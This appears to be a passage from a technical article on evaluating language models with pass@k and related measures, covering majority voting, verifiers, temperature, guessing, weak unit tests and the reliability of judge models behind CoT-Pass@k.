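| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
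| DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B | 67.7% | 81.2% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 40.3% | 36.2% | 28.9% | 19.1% |

QwQ-32B-Preview scores five points higher than DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B on greedy accuracy, but 14 points lower when all 16 samples have to be correct. Liu and colleagues interpret the drop from the first measure to the second as a sign of unstable reasoning, but part of the difference comes from comparing greedy decoding with sampling. The distilled model gets at least half of its samples right on 81% of problems, so its greedy score of 68% was probably a poor measure of its ability.

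Large gaps between pass@3 and pass^3 remain in 2026. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fall by a factor of two to three from the first measure to the second. Results are more mixed in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. In one category of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it solved each task in either all three attempts or none. In another, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

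Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make agents more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was still low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Random token choice can't fully explain the variation, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it.

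### Choosing among several answers

A user who finds pass@1 too low can draw several samples and choose one. The simplest method is *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, which groups the samples by final answer and returns the most common answer. It needs no checker, and it can work even when the success rate is one half or lower, as long as no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

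Suppose a problem has only one plausible wrong answer. If the success rate is 0.6, a majority vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. If the success rate is 0.4, the same votes are right 27% and 2% of the time. Voting therefore makes a model's answers more consistent, but it also makes them wrong more often on problems where the success rate is below one half.

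*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as samples are added, the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on how the model's answers are distributed. This explains why voting gained so little from extra samples in Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the new correct answers were too rare to win the vote. When a model is already right most of the time, voting can remove the last few errors. According to figures that Garre and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o4-mini with a Python interpreter had a pass@1 of 99.5% on AIME 2025 and scored 100% with majority voting over eight samples.

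Another method, *best-of-n*, scores each sample with a reward model, which is trained to judge the quality of answers, and returns the one with the highest score. This can select a correct answer even when it is rare. But Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, drawing more samples can make the worst case worse, because each extra sample may be a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. They instead discard the infrequent answers first and then choose the highest-scoring of the rest. This protects against rare wrong answers with inflated scores, but it also loses correct answers that are very rare.

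*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the selected answers the *generation-verification gap*. The gap can be large even with few samples. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues drew four samples per problem from small open models and compared several ways of choosing among them. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with majority voting, in percentage points.

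| Way of choosing | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | JEEBench (Indian entrance examination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice (pass@4) | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Stronger model, free reasoning | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Stronger model, structured checklist | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| The same model checks its own answers, structured checklist | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The stronger model recovered much of the gap, while self-checking did more harm than good. The small models approved their own solutions about ten times as often as the stronger model did, so their approval was weak evidence. Agrawal and colleagues also give a rule for when a checker should overrule a vote. If answers with three votes are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (1 to 4), a checker's approval should overturn the vote only when the checker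 is more than 16 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one.

The stronger model had an advantage in this experiment because half of the problems were altered versions of existing ones, and the researchers had kept only the altered problems that this model answered correctly. On the unaltered problems, the checklist method still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. In practice, though, a user with access to a stronger model could just ask it to solve the problem.

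A trained checker helps most where checking is much easier than solving. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On problems where the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, majority voting picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the trained checker did so 3.1% of the time. On GSM8K, the checker gained only about one point over voting.

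Sometimes choosing among several samples can barely improve on the first one. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew groups of five samples from a Qwen model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found that all five agreed in 87.5% of groups. A perfect selector would have been only three percentage points more accurate than the first sample. One selector based on a language model fixed 5 of the 18 wrong first answers it could have fixed, but it replaced 15 correct first answers with wrong ones.

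### Which measure suits which use

Pass@1 averaged over many samples, at the settings the user will run, is the best guide for someone who will take the first answer. A greedy score is relevant only if the product uses greedy decoding. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how much reliability matters depends on whether a person reviews the output. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but the same error rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

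For an unattended agent, pass^k is more informative, with k set to the number of times the agent will do the job. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake. If occasional mistakes are tolerable and easy to reverse, G-Pass@k with a threshold below 1 is a fairer test. With a threshold just above one half, G-Pass@k also gives a lower bound on the accuracy of majority voting, since an answer that makes up more than half the samples always wins.

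Pass@k is the right measure for a search with an exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. In that case, k should be the number of attempts the user can afford. On SWE-bench Lite, at 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts at each, for about $11 in total. GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt at each and cost $39. The cheaper model was therefore the better buy, despite being worse on a single attempt, provided that the tests could identify its correct solutions.

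Pass@k is also relevant to tests for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that writes a working cyberattack 1% of the time has a pass@1 that looks reassuring, but it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. This applies when failed attempts are quick and low-risk and the attacker can tell which one worked, as with a program that either breaks into a server or doesn't. If each attempt takes months or risks discovery, pass@1 matters much more.

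An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 attempts should still be cautious. Even if the true success rate were 3%, all 100 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, and an attacker who made another 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

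## What does the shape of a pass@k curve reveal?

A pass@k curve shows how pass@k grows with k, which evaluators usually plot on a logarithmic scale. If the samples are independent, the success rates on the individual problems determine the whole curve. For a benchmark of T problems,

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$.

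The previous section described an erratic model, which is right half the time on every problem, and a steady model, which is always right on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass@k curves differ at every k above 1.

| k | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

The curve of any other model with a pass@1 of 0.5 lies between these two. Extra attempts help most when the success rate is the same on every problem, because 1 − (1−p)^k is a concave function of p. They don't help when every success rate is 0 or 1. The variance of the success rate across problems equals (1 − pass@2) − (1 − pass@1)², so the first two points on the curve are enough to calculate it. The variance is 0 for the erratic model and 0.25, the highest possible value, for the steady one.

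### Which problems make the curve rise

The increase from pass@k to pass@(k+1) is the probability that the first correct sample comes on attempt k+1. For a single problem, this is p(1−p)^k, where p is the probability that any one sample is correct. When k is large, easy problems add almost nothing because the model has nearly always solved them by then, and very hard problems add almost nothing because the next sample will probably fail too. A problem contributes most when p is 1/(k+1).

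Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, call this the Goldilocks effect and calculate that problems contribute at least 37% of the maximum over a roughly 20-fold range of success rates. At k = 100, that range is about 0.16% to 3%. The slope of the curve at k is therefore a rough count of the problems with success rates near 1/k.

For a problem with a low success rate, the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises from 10% to 90% as k grows by a factor of about 22. A curve that climbs over a much wider range of k must come from problems with very different success rates. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, had a pass@1 of 0.27% and a pass@10,000 of 57% on problems from MATH. With the same success rate on every problem, it would have reached 93% by k = 1,000. Over the same increase in k, Gemma-2B improved 300-fold on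 the programming problems of CodeContests, from 0.02% to 7.1%. Equal success rates would have taken it to about 86%, so its few successes came from a small minority of the problems.

The steepness of the curve is also limited, because doubling k never raises pass@k by more than 25 percentage points. If x is the probability that k samples all fail on a problem, doubling k adds x − x² to that problem's score, which is at most 1/4. The erratic model reaches this limit between k = 1 and k = 2. By the same argument, if a doubling adds 10 points, there must be at least 40% of the problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

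A flat stretch of the curve shows that few problems have success rates near 1/k. It can't show whether the success rates on unsolved problems are zero or just much lower than 1/k. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. The curves would look the same whether the models needed a million attempts or could never succeed.

When a problem's success rate p is low, pass@k depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. Multiplying every success rate by ten would therefore shift the curve left by a factor of ten without changing its shape. Brown and colleagues saw roughly this pattern within model families, where the curves of smaller and larger models nearly coincided when shifted sideways. The simplest explanation is that a larger model's success rates are higher by about the same factor on most problems, though other changes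 could produce similar curves.

The curvature can also mislead. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curves of two Qwen3 models bent downwards while those of two Llama-3.2 models mostly bent upwards, and interprets this as a sign of behavioural differences between the families. But with k on a logarithmic scale, the curve for a single problem with success rate p bends upwards until k reaches about 1/p and downwards after that. These curves end at k = 32, so an upward bend may mean only that many of the problems have success rates below 1/32. The Llama models scored lower on average, so the benchmarks may just have been harder for them.

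RLVR tends to move a model towards the steady pattern. Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems on the Minerva mathematics benchmark had success rates near 1, fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had no observed successes. The first change raises pass@1, and all three flatten the curve.

### Pass@k as an average over reliability thresholds

Dragoi and colleagues describe the spread of success rates more directly with *Cover@τ*. This measure, written $G(\tau)$, is the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at least τ. The erratic model's Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 above it. The steady model's is 0.5 at every threshold above 0.

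Dragoi and colleagues prove with calculus that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, but there is a simpler way to see it. Imagine deciding whether each sample succeeds by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting it as a success if the number is no higher than p. At least one of k samples then succeeds exactly when the smallest of the k numbers is no higher than p. So pass@k is the average of Cover@τ when τ is the smallest of k random numbers. That smallest number exceeds τ with probability (1−τ)^k, which gives it the probability density k(1−τ)^(k−1), known as the Beta(1, k) distribution. The result is

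$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. This area is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.5 for the erratic model, and of height 0.5 and width 1 for the steady model. At k = 4, 94% of the weight lies below τ = 0.5, where the erratic model covers every problem, so its pass@4 is 0.94.

As k grows, nearly all of the weight moves to very low thresholds. Thresholds below 0.05 have 5% of the weight at k = 1, 40% at k = 10 and 99.4% at k = 100. At k = 1,000, half of the weight lies below 0.0007. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts contributes 0.993 to the average at that k, while one that it always solves contributes 1. Pass@1,000 therefore barely rises when the model goes from solving such a problem rarely to solving it reliably. As k increases without limit, pass@k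 approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero, which could include problems that the model solves only by guessing.

If one model has a higher Cover@τ than another at every threshold, it also has a higher pass@k at every k, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the erratic model's pass@k is never below the steady model's, yet the steady model covers more problems at every threshold above 0.5.

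Dragoi and colleagues used Cover@τ to compare several RLVR methods, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO, GSPO and PPO are standard training algorithms. KL-Cov adds a penalty meant to stop the model's token choices from becoming too predictable, and Unlikeliness gives extra reward for correct samples that the model was unlikely to produce. The test problems differed from the training problems. For Reasoning Gym, they trained the models on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested them on integration. For OMEGA, they averaged the results of five mathematical tasks.

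| Method | Reasoning Gym: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
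| Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO ranked first on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but third on Cover@0.8, more than seven points behind KL-Cov. On OMEGA, KL-Cov led on every measure, while GSPO rose from fifth on Cover@0.2 to second on Cover@0.8. The OMEGA pass@1 scores of GRPO, GSPO and PPO are within about half a point of each other, so their order means little, but GSPO reliably solved noticeably more problems than the other two.

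### Why some curves follow a power law

Brown and colleagues found that −log(pass@k) is often approximately proportional to a negative power of k, a relationship called a *power law*. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the unsolved share, which is the average probability that all k attempts fail. In that range, each tenfold increase in k therefore divides the unsolved share by about the same factor.

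This is puzzling because no individual problem behaves that way. If each sample has a 0.01 chance of success, the probability that every sample fails is 37% after 100 samples and 0.004% after 1,000. This decay is exponential, so it eventually becomes much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the decay was exponential on each problem even though the average followed a power law.

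This happens because different problems account for most of the unsolved share at different values of k. Suppose success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share is then the integral of (1−p)^k, which is 1/(k+1). It falls from about 9% after 10 samples to 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in k divides it by about ten. Nearly all the problems that made up most of the unsolved share at k = 10 are solved by k = 1,000, but there are always harder problems, which make up most of what remains.

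Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, meaning how thickly the problems are spread around each value of p. If, for very small p,

$$f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

then, for large k,

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where C and b are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is also just a constant. They also prove the converse under mild assumptions: a power law in k implies this pattern of very hard problems. An even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.5, very low success rates are more common, and a tenfold increase in k divides the unsolved share by only about 3.2.

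The hardest problems determine the curve's shape at large k. In the evenly spread example, the hardest 1% of problems account for more than 99.99% of the unsolved share at k = 1,000. Removing them would divide that share by about 23,000 but raise pass@1 by only half a percentage point. The exponent b therefore depends on which problems are in the benchmark as well as on the model.

For the Pythia models, the exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from the spread of success rates closely matched the one fitted to the curve. Both estimates came from the same samples, so the match supports the mathematics but doesn't explain why so many benchmarks have the mix of hard problems needed for a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to power laws than to less interesting curves.

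The unsolved share does not always follow a power law. If every problem's success rate is above some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. This must happen on any real benchmark whose problems all have nonzero success rates, because a finite set of problems has a lowest success rate. Brown and colleagues also found that their formula fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems. These are further reasons not to trust a straight line extended beyond the last measured point.

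### Why a steep curve does not measure diversity

For a given k, a model's pass@k on a single problem depends only on its success rate, as the formula in Yu's *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (2025) shows. This is why Models B and D in the Game of 24 example had the same pass@k. Researchers still often treat pass@k as a measure of variety. Yu calls it a diagnostic of a model's "reasoning diversity", and Le and colleagues write that a larger k rewards exploration.

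A model with more varied solutions can have a lower pass@k than a less varied one. If a model solves a problem by a single route with probability 0.3, its pass@8 is 0.94. A model with ten routes has the same pass@k curve if it uses each with probability 0.03, but its pass@8 falls to 0.83 if it uses each with probability 0.02.

The gap between pass@k and pass@1 doesn't measure solution diversity. Yu shows that this gap disappears as a model concentrates on one correct solution. But it also disappears if the model becomes reliable while using many solutions. For example, when the success rate on a problem rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the gap between pass@8 and pass@1 shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05, however many different correct solutions the model uses.

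Pass@k and solution diversity are easy to confuse because a change in training can improve both. Le and colleagues trained models on several rewordings of each question to encourage different approaches. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base reached a pass@32 of 57.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.5% after standard RLVR. The model found a correct answer within 32 attempts more often, but that doesn't necessarily mean it used more approaches. Le and colleagues measured the variety of the training responses separately, by comparing numerical representations of their text.

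Variety affects the chance of success when attempts are not independent. Suppose a problem has ten plausible strategies and only one works. A model that picks a strategy at random each time has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, while a model that tries each strategy once is certain to succeed. The standard pass@k formula doesn't apply to the second model, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones.

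When samples are independent, a steep pass@k curve shows that the model succeeds occasionally on many problems. Someone with a good checker can gain a lot from drawing more samples, even if every correct sample uses the same method.

### How temperature changes the curve

Temperature changes the curve by changing the model's success rates on individual problems. At temperature 0, apart from small hardware effects, every success rate is 0 or 1, so the curve is flat. Raising the temperature makes some correct answers less reliable but gives the model a chance of solving problems it would otherwise always fail.

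Orly and colleagues measured success rates for four open models on programming, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. At very high temperatures, success rates approached zero.

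In *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, Jeong (2026) analyses an idealised setting in which temperature applies to whole answers rather than to tokens. In this setting, raising the temperature helps on a problem if the language model gives its correct answers lower scores than its average answer, and hurts if the correct answers are already among its highest-scoring ones.

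For any single problem, the best temperature is the same at every k, because the temperature that maximises p, the chance that one sample is correct, also maximises 1 − (1−p)^k. But the best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k, as it did for one of the Codex models. This can happen only if the best temperature differs between problems. The usual explanation, that diversity helps more when k is larger, is incomplete because it leaves out these differences.

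Jeong gives an example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. As the temperature rises from the lowest setting considered to the highest, the success rate falls steadily on the easy problems and rises on the hard ones.

| Temperature | Success rate, easy problems | Success rate, hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| Two thirds of the way up | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.990 |
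| Highest | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.983 |

The lowest temperature is best for a single attempt. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all of the easy problems anyway, so a higher temperature can help by improving its chance on the hard ones, even if it does worse on the easy ones.

The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In another of Jeong's examples, hard problems make up 80% of the benchmark and benefit strongly from a higher temperature, so the highest setting is best for one attempt. But the model solves the easy problems less reliably at that setting. With more attempts, those problems become the main limit on the score, and a lower setting is better.

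A pass@k curve measured at one temperature can understate what the model would achieve at values of k where another temperature works better. For Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each k. This mix beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but choosing the best single temperature for each k removed most of that advantage.

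The same problem affects comparisons between models. Yue and colleagues sampled both base and RLVR-trained models at temperature 0.6, but RLVR had made the trained models' token choices more predictable. When they raised a trained model's temperature until its choices were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but still trailed the base model's. The difference in predictability therefore explained only part of the gap.

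## Does one correct answer in many attempts show that a model can solve the problem?

Yue and colleagues count a problem as solvable by a model if any one of k samples is correct, even when k is 1,024. For that one success to show that the model can reason its way to the answer, the checker must have been right to accept it, the answer must have come from sound reasoning rather than a guess, and the model must not have arrived at that reasoning by luck. These conditions become less certain as k grows, because more samples give more chances for an accidental success.

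### Guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 6% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 64 attempts, a 23% chance in 256, and a 64% chance in 1,024. At k = 1,024, it would therefore "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem for their AIME 2024 curves. They list 23 of the 30 problems as solvable by one base model and 19 as solvable by its RLVR-trained version. These counts alone don't establish whether the models were guessing. Even with that many samples, a model that keeps giving the same few wrong answers tries far fewer numbers than a random generator does, and it may never hit the right one.

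Guessing takes fewer attempts when a task has fewer possible answers. One probability task in the OMEGA benchmark has only about 30 different answers in its test set. Dragoi and colleagues found that a Qwen model without RLVR training reached a pass@k of 1 on this task at k = 8,192, which they attributed to the small number of answers. This is an inference, since they didn't report reading the model's reasoning, but it is reasonable because picking at random from about 30 answers would get almost every problem right within a few hundred attempts. On a version of the task that differed from the training problems, the same model beat its RLVR-trained versions at large k. The untrained model's coverage fell sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted only problems with a success rate of at least 2.5%.

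A model's guesses can also be much better than random. If the wording of an AIME problem narrows the answer to 50 plausible numbers, guessing among those gives a 73% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, compared with 6% for guessing among all 1,000 possible answers.

Many lucky answers don't look like guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, show samples from Qwen2.5-32B that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One AIME problem concerns rhombuses ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. In the sample, the model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, which should have led to 960. It then put a corner in the wrong place,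 which halved the result to the correct answer, 480.

In one sampled solution, for the area of a heptagon, the terms add up to about 522, but the stated total is 588, the correct answer. Another, for a problem about a tetrahedron, uses a wrong volume formula, skips the calculation with the words "After calculating the values", and gives the correct answer, 104. The tetrahedron problem is from 2024, so the model may have seen its answer in training. This is unlikely for the heptagon problem, which is from 2025, because Wen and colleagues say the 2025 problems came out after the model's training data ended.

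These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how common such luck is. But the notation of Wen and colleagues helps to show where it matters most. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a sample's reasoning is sound, α the probability of a right answer given sound reasoning, and β the probability of a right answer given unsound reasoning. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning is

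$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{right})=\frac{p_c\,\alpha}{p_c\,\alpha+(1-p_c)\,\beta}$$

Suppose a model gets the right answer 90% of the time when it reasons soundly (α = 0.9) and 0.2% of the time when it doesn't (β = 0.002), which is the chance of guessing one number out of 500. If it reasons soundly in 20% of samples, 99% of its right answers come from sound reasoning. That share falls to 31% if it reasons soundly once in a thousand samples, and to 4% if it does so once in ten thousand. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on hard problems, where a right answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning.

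### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A correct program is much harder to guess than a correct number, because it has to produce the right output for every test input rather than match a single answer. Yue et al. and Wen et al. therefore treat pass@k as reliable for code.

That depends on the tests. A program that sorts every list except an empty one will pass any set of tests that doesn't include an empty list. Brown and colleagues warn that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can wrongly accept or reject programs.

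Let f be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong sample, and suppose for simplicity that it never rejects a right one. On a problem with success rate p, the checker then rejects a sample with probability (1−p)(1−f), so the measured score is

$$\text{measured pass@}k=1-\big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^k$$

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that never produces a correct answer has a measured pass@1 of only 0.01 but a measured pass@256 of 0.92.

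This assumes that the checker is equally lenient on every problem. If the tests for a tenth of the problems accept 10% of wrong programs and the tests for the rest are perfect, the average error rate is still 1%, but the measured pass@256 is only 0.10. An evaluator therefore needs to know which problems have weak tests, not just the average error rate.

Weak tests also raise some models' scores more than others'. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) checked programs with the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and used extended versions of those tests to judge whether the programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false acceptances on HumanEval+, MBPP+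 and CodeContests. A comparison at large k can therefore overstate how well the weaker model performs relative to the stronger one.

More attempts don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. If a user keeps sampling until a program passes the tests, the probability that it is correct is p/(p + (1−p)f), where p is the probability that an attempt is correct and f is the probability that an incorrect program passes. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, it is 72%. With p = 0.001 and the same f, it is 5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* credits the 2024 work with showing that false acceptances limit the accuracy of resampling in this way, and that the best number of attempts is often small. On hard problems, most programs that eventually pass are wrong, so a user for whom mistakes are harmful should stop sampling early.

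### What people found when they read the reasoning

Guessing could distort their mathematics results, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning themselves. For each problem that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, they read every sample with a correct answer to see whether its reasoning was sound.

For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B many times for an answer without written reasoning, and dropped a problem if the model was occasionally right but less than about 5% of the time. They kept problems that it often got right, since those were probably easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, so even a small model could sometimes get the right answer to 40% of AIME 2024 without writing any reasoning. On the remaining 18, the pass@k curves of the base and trained models showed much the same pattern as before.

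The table shows how many of the rarely solved problems had at least one sound solution. It leaves out one AIME problem on which the base model's reasoning skipped too many steps to judge.

| Problems | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

This is decent evidence against the view that rare successes are all luck, and the base models did no worse than the trained ones. But the AIME sample is tiny, and five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The filter also misses lucky answers that depend on the written reasoning, as in the example where a rhombus was treated as a square.

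The check also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. In its last calculation, the sample gives a total as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2×234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the answer, 73, is right. Many teachers would give the solution most of the marks because the method in that last calculation is fine, but a strict reader would reject it.

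Even a solution with no mistakes can be the result of luck. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, each between two sensible options, and the model chooses at random. On average, one sample in 1,024 will get all ten right, so a batch of 1,024 samples has a 63% chance of containing a completely sound solution. Yue and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which random tokens eventually spell out a correct solution, and rightly say that this would take an astronomical number of samples. But lucky choices between sensible steps need far fewer. Most people would hesitate to say that a model can solve a problem if it can produce every step of the solution but picks the right steps only by chance.

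### CoT-Pass@k

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is too slow, so Wen and colleagues used another language model to check them. Their measure, *CoT-Pass@k*, counts a sample as a success only if its final answer is right and the judge model approves its chain of thought. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that it counts only the right answers with approved reasoning. If 4 of 64 samples have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of those 4, the estimated pass@16 is 0.69 and the estimated CoT-Pass@16 is 0.25.

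The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues instructed it to go through the solution step by step, list any errors even if the final answer was correct, and end with a yes or a no. They ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. As k grew, the base model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained model's CoT-Pass@k stayed clearly higher at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with a larger gap on AIME 2025. They concluded that many of the base model's successes at large k were lucky and that RLVR had extended what the model could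 really solve.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets of competition problems, the base model could already solve most problems properly given enough attempts, because they were easy or it had seen them in training. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. RLVR also produced no clear gap at large k in mathematics when the starting point was a distilled model, even on CoT-Pass@k. In the first version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had claimed more broadly that RLVR improves CoT-Pass@k at every k.

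To check the judge, Wen and colleagues read solutions to problems where the base model got a few right answers but the judge approved none of the solutions, and they agreed with the judge's objections. They also repeated the AIME evaluation with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which approved slightly fewer solutions but showed the same trends. Neither check measures how often the judge approves bad reasoning. The first covered only rejected solutions, and the judges in the second could agree because they share a weakness.

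### Testing the judges with deliberate errors

In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judges notice errors at all. They took 720 correctly answered solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, ranging from school examinations to olympiads. They then made four damaged copies of each solution:

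- In the first, they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer correct.
- In the second, they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct final answer back at the end.
- In the third, they changed only the final answer.
- In the fourth, they replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared, so the reasoning seemed to support it.

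Three judges used the original instructions to assess every copy. One is R1-distill, which Wen and colleagues used, and the other two are larger. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge approved by majority.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
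| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge's verdicts. Changing only the final answer made the two larger judges reject most solutions, but they approved more when the reasoning contained the same wrong answer. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the reasoning and the final answer agree. R1-distill doesn't fit that description, but its results are arguably worse, since it approved 71% of solutions with a plainly wrong final answer.

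The damage was mild in some cases. The steps after the changed number still use the original value, so a lenient judge might treat the change as a typo, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether the number mattered later. Deleting the last quarter of a long solution may also remove only the double-checking. Still, the judge was told to look for a solution free of reasoning errors, explicitly including arithmetic mistakes and missing steps.

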